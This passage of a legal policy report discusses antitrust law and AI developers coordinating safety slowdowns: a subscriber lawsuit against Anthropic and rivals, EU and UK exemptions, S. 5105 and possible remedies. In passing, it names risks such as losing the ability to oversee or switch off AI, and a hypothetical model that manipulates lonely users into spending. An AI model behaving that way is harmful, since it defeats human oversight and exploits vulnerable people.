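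The act does not make a project legal. A court can still find that it harms competition more than it helps. The protection also stops where the partners:

- exchange information about prices, costs or marketing that the research does not reasonably require;
- restrict how a member markets or supplies its products, with some exceptions for joint production;
- divide up the market;
- limit a member's other research, unless this is reasonably necessary to protect the project's secrets or results.

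The act would clearly cover a joint laboratory that studies deception in AI models, but not a promise by its members to hold off training more capable models until the laboratory had finished. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* also notes that the key protection applies to people making or performing "a contract", so developers that cooperate informally may not get it.

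The act gives organisations that set standards their own protection, but does not extend it to the companies that take part in them. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic launch their standards body, it might qualify for this protection by giving outsiders a fair say and a right of appeal. The three companies could still face antitrust claims if they used its meetings to discuss release dates.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

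On 18 September 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under section 1, in a case that tests these rules. They seek triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement. The plaintiffs live in Florida and California and want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

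The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as an offer and the replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis as acceptance. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs don't accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that they also allege a private side to the agreement, in which a working group of company representatives had met regularly since July.

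The claimed harm is unusual because no price went up. The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay for future improvements as well as today's model, so subscribers overpay if the improvements arrive more slowly. The plaintiffs call this a "quality-adjusted overcharge". For example, if 20 million people pay $20 a month and a slowdown makes the service worth 5 percent less for a year, each loses $12, for a total of $240 million, which the court would triple to $720 million.

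The plaintiffs' best evidence is an open invitation followed by three quick public replies, a sequence that resembles *Interstate Circuit*. Amodei also wrote that coordination would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which gives them a motive to act together. Three of the four companies had been talking in private. A judge could find this enough to let the plaintiffs demand internal messages, which would be serious for the companies even if they eventually won.

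But the distributors imposed the particular prices requested in the cinema letters. The AI companies named no speed, and none of them seems to have done anything afterwards that depended on the others. The case against SpaceXAI looks weakest, because OpenAI named only Google DeepMind and Anthropic when it confirmed the private talks.

The exchange about an antitrust waiver is also weaker evidence than the plaintiffs claim. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a waiver for certain safety conversations, and Altman replied that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption or legislation. The plaintiffs present this as proof that the companies knew the risk and went ahead, but a careful company would ask for a waiver before doing anything illegal. In the fuller passage that Huamani quotes, Altman was talking about starting "the work of providing this confidence", which can mean safety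 checks that OpenAI is free to adopt alone.

Proving harm may be harder still. According to Levine, the plaintiffs concede in their complaint that the slowdown has not yet affected the products on sale, because development takes months. To win damages, they would have to show how good Claude or ChatGPT would have been without the agreement, in a year when both improved very quickly. If the court applied the rule of reason, they would also have to account for continued competition from Meta, which opposed the slowdown. Their request for an order against the agreement is stronger, because it requires only a threat of harm.

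By 3 October the plaintiffs had served the complaint on all four companies, whose responses were due on 14 and 15 October. The court had not yet allowed the plaintiffs to represent other subscribers. The first case conference is set for 23 December 2026, and no ruling on the merits appears to have been reported by early December.

### How European and British law differ

An agreement made in California can also break European law if it affects customers in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, as well as "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly coordinate without a full agreement. A single exchange of sensitive plans between rivals can be enough to violate it. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

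The main difference is that European law has a built-in exemption, which in principle is open even to a limit on output. The companies must prove that their agreement:

1. improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress;
2. gives consumers a fair share of the benefit;
3. restricts competition no more than necessary;
4. leaves substantial competition in place.

In the CECED case of 1999, manufacturers with more than 90 percent of European washing machine sales agreed to stop making and importing their least efficient models. The European Commission exempted the agreement. It calculated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of buying better machines. The manufacturers could still compete on price, design and further improvements in efficiency.

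In 2021, the Commission ruled that BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had broken antitrust law by agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, although they had the technology to do it. There was no price-fixing in this case either. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million, while Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. An agreement to withdraw AI models that fail a safety test would resemble the washing machine case, while a general promise to improve models more slowly would be closer to the diesel case.

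Developers could make a good argument that a joint pause is necessary, since a company that stops alone mostly loses its lead to others. They would have more trouble showing that enough competition remained, because they compete mainly on new capabilities. They would also have to judge for themselves whether they qualified for an exemption, since the EU ended its system of advance exemptions in 2004.

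An EU regulation automatically exempts many joint research agreements. The reasoning, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, is that partners with complementary skills are likely to promote progress. Competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is 25 percent or less, so a project that included most of the leading developers might not qualify. It could still be legal, but the partners would need to check it against the four conditions.

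British law has almost the same prohibition and the same exemption. To qualify for the exemption, companies normally have to show that the affected customers are no worse off. Since 2023, the UK's competition authority has let companies count the benefits to everyone in the country, but only for climate agreements. Suppose that a pause costs each of 10 million British subscribers £50 in delayed improvements, and that the added safety is worth £10 to each of the country's roughly 69 million people. Counting everyone, the pause brings £690 million of benefits for £500 million of costs. Counting only subscribers, the benefits are £100 million, and the agreement would not qualify for the exemption.

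## Whether AI developers should get an antitrust exemption

An American developer that joined a coordinated pause would have to rely on a safety argument that no court has yet accepted. Several companies have therefore asked the government to protect them in advance. Their case depends partly on how much cooperation antitrust law prevents.

### How much antitrust law deters cooperation

Much of the evidence comes from people who want the law changed. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often say in off-the-record meetings that their companies' lawyers are a central reason they do not work together more. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw may need to call a rival the same day, but legal review can take much longer. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, predicted that without official guidance, cautious legal departments would probably not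 let ordinary staff at rival companies cooperate much. Anthropic had asked regulators for such guidance in 2023.

In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors, partly because the guidelines did not address technologies such as AI. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal (Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*).

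The old guidelines contained safe harbours, which are rules that protect defined conduct. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, describes two. The agencies presumed that a collaboration was lawful if its members together held no more than 20 percent of the market, and that a research venture was lawful if at least three independent rivals could do similar research. With five leading developers, a joint project between two could have met the research test, but a project among three could not. Withdrawing the guidelines therefore made joint research riskier. It did not remove any protection for a joint pause, because neither safe harbour covered agreements that are illegal per se.

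Developers have also cooperated a good deal without an exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, and the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange warnings. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have avoided testing unreleased models because they feared regulators, but each also had a commercial reason to hide its next product from the other. In *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, Hoffman (2026) doubts that such competitive executives would form a cartel.

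The damages that subscribers could win also look small for companies of this size. In the earlier example, a six-month slowdown would cost 20 million subscribers $120 million, and tripled damages would be $360 million. Anthropic will owe SpaceX that much for less than four days of computing power at full delivery. Business customers could claim far more, however, and any plaintiff whose case went ahead could demand internal messages. Companies also have good reason to fear lawsuits, since subscribers sued four of them six days after Amodei's September essay. Antitrust law is therefore a good explanation for why companies have not agreed on delays, but not for why individual companies have not admitted evaluators or delayed their own models, which each could do alone.

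### The possible remedies

| Remedy | Who grants it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice Department | Available, but no AI developer appears to have published one for a joint slowdown |
| New guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | Comments closed in April; no replacement appears to have followed |
| Narrow statute (S. 5105) | Congress | Introduced in July and sent to committee |
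| Supervised voluntary agreement | President and attorney general | The law exists; no agreement on AI safety appears to |
| Broad exemption for slowing down | Congress | Companies have asked; the administration is hostile |

In a **business review letter**, the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a plan the company has described. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. A favourable letter does not bind courts, states or customers, and the department can change its mind. Just Security objects that replies often take months, but the agencies can work faster. In March 2020 they promised to answer pandemic-related requests within seven days. That July the department cleared a plan by six drug companies to share information about factories for antibody treatments. That plan was meant to increase output, so it is a weak precedent for a pause.

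From 23 February to 24 April 2026, the agencies asked for public comments on possible new guidelines for collaboration among competitors. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, proposed safe harbours for research ventures, data centre projects, common standards (including safety tests) and some information sharing. Abbott would exclude "naked agreements" on price or output, so a simple promise to delay models would probably get no protection.

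The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information* asked for a safe harbour for AI safety and security. It argued that the agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity covers technical details such as attackers' network addresses but does not adequately cover jailbreaks. ITIF wants the agencies to start by restoring an older safe harbour for data that is more than three months old, comes from at least five companies and does not reveal any one company's figures. These conditions suit price surveys, but a jailbreak warning is useful only if it is recent and specific, so it would need a separate rule.

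**A narrow statute.** On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, with sponsors from both parties in the House. Policy Soup's *S. 5105* (2026) describes it as a bill about sharing information on the risks of frontier models. According to Just Security, whose writers support the bill, it also protects companies that help one another or coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI. It covers six kinds of danger:

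- theft, distillation or use as a weapon by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security;
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons;
- certain serious risks to critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of the ability to oversee AI or switch it off;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these risks;
- weak security that creates one of these risks or that one of the four countries exploits.

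A company that relied on the law would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address these dangers. It would need internal controls on how it used what it learned, and it would have to notify the Justice Department before any coordinated delay. The department could still ask a court to stop conduct that was reasonably likely to make the dangers worse.

S. 5105 went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but no such exemption appears to have become law. If Congress does not pass S. 5105 before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

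The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president invite companies to make a voluntary agreement that helps national defence, which the act defines broadly. Officials chair the meetings and keep records, and the attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Companies have a defence against federal and similar state antitrust claims for what they do under the agreement. The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. In August 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this law to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. The White House task force already meets with six AI companies, so it could help arrange such an agreement, but the administration would have to want one.

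In September, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for safety conversations. Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) explains that governments would only have to permit the talks, not take part in them. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Permission to talk would not necessarily protect an agreement that came out of the talks. Regulators cannot grant a full exemption on their own because they cannot stop customers from suing.

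As a middle option, Felstead proposes that Congress amend the law on joint research to allow limits on output if companies can show that the limits reduce a specific danger. The process would be public, with a time limit and review.

### Three views of what the law should do

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a group of antitrust experts, whom it quoted anonymously.

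Some thought existing law was enough. One conceded that fear of lawsuits might deter useful cooperation but saw "little reason to clutter the law with bespoke exceptions", and suggested a standards body instead. Another thought the developers had already shown that they lacked the incentive to make AI safe, and wanted the government to regulate them in advance rather than grant an exemption and rely on them to restrain themselves.

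The most common answer was that companies need official guidance but no exemption. One expert wanted agencies to issue review letters promptly, which would reassure companies and set limits, and warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law. But guidance is also easier to withdraw, and the agencies withdrew the last guidelines without replacing them. A Just Security article therefore recommends guidance first and then a statute, adding that guidance cannot stop private lawsuits. It notes that the agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity left companies uncertain until Congress acted the next year.

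Supporters of broad protection think companies need to agree on the pace of development itself. Amodei says some of the most useful coordination is "legally challenging" and "will require government support". Almost none of the Chamber's experts wanted Congress to write an exemption for AI. But they were answering as specialists in competition law, and the case for a broad exemption depends largely on how dangerous AI is. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe within a year will accept much more harm to competition than someone who expects ordinary product faults.

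### Official opposition and the replies to it

Three days after Amodei's essay, Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption and new regulations at the same time. He said such companies wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", which is similar to the administration's charge of "moat-digging". *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

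Ferguson objected to combining a slowdown with regulation. The companies can argue that a slowdown alone makes it easier for challengers to catch up, but regulations that are too expensive for smaller companies could keep those challengers out. An exemption would therefore be easier to defend if Congress considered it separately from any licensing rules and did not let companies in the agreement act against those that didn't join.

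The administration supports some coordination. In April it promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, and Ferguson's vote to keep the 2000 guidelines suggests he might support new ones. Protection for sharing warnings therefore has a much better chance than protection for slowing down.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. They propose structured safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Companies could start these talks without waiting for Congress, and clear rules would help keep them from discussing prices. However, careful procedures would not protect the companies if the talks ended in an agreement to delay their models.

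### A six-month delay after a failed test

Suppose an outside evaluator finds that a new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and five developers agree not to release any model with that ability for six months while they work on safeguards.

| Remedy | Protection for the delay | Who could still sue |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable business review letter | The Justice Department does not intend to sue | States and customers |
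| Guidelines like Abbott's | Probably none, though the shared test and the warning would be safer | Agencies, states and customers |
| S. 5105 | A defence in court, if the companies notified the department first | Anyone who disputes their motives |
| Supervised voluntary agreement | A defence for everything the government approved | Anyone who argues that they went further |
| Broad exemption | Probably full protection | Depends on the wording |

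S. 5105 fits this case well because biological weapons are on its list. It would probably not cover the same delay if the test had shown that the model manipulates lonely users into spending money. The requirement to act only for safety could also be a problem if, for example, an executive had written that the delay would save a billion dollars in computing costs, because a plaintiff would present the message as proof of a second motive. Courts could reduce this problem by asking whether the company would have supported the delay without the savings.

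A supervised agreement would give the companies more certainty, but the government would have to set it up before the test failed. None of the American remedies would protect the companies in Europe. Constantin points out that the only comparable European safe harbour for standards among competitors covers sustainability.

Several safeguards could address objections to the delay. A government observer at every meeting could stop a conversation that turned to prices or customers, though not a private call afterwards. Public minutes would let outsiders judge whether safety was a pretext. The companies would have to remove details that could help someone make the virus, so the observer should check what they removed. An end date would keep the delay from becoming a permanent limit on competition, especially if extending it required another failed test. A developer whose model passed the test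 should be free to release it, so that the group could not hold back a safer rival. To show that they were using the time for safety work, the companies could report their progress to the evaluator every month, and the delay could end early if they fixed the problem.

The companies could test the law now, before any model fails, by sending the Justice Department this rule in writing. A quick and favourable reply would remove one possible plaintiff, while a refusal would support their claim that they need a statute. If they never ask, it will be harder to believe that antitrust law is stopping them.
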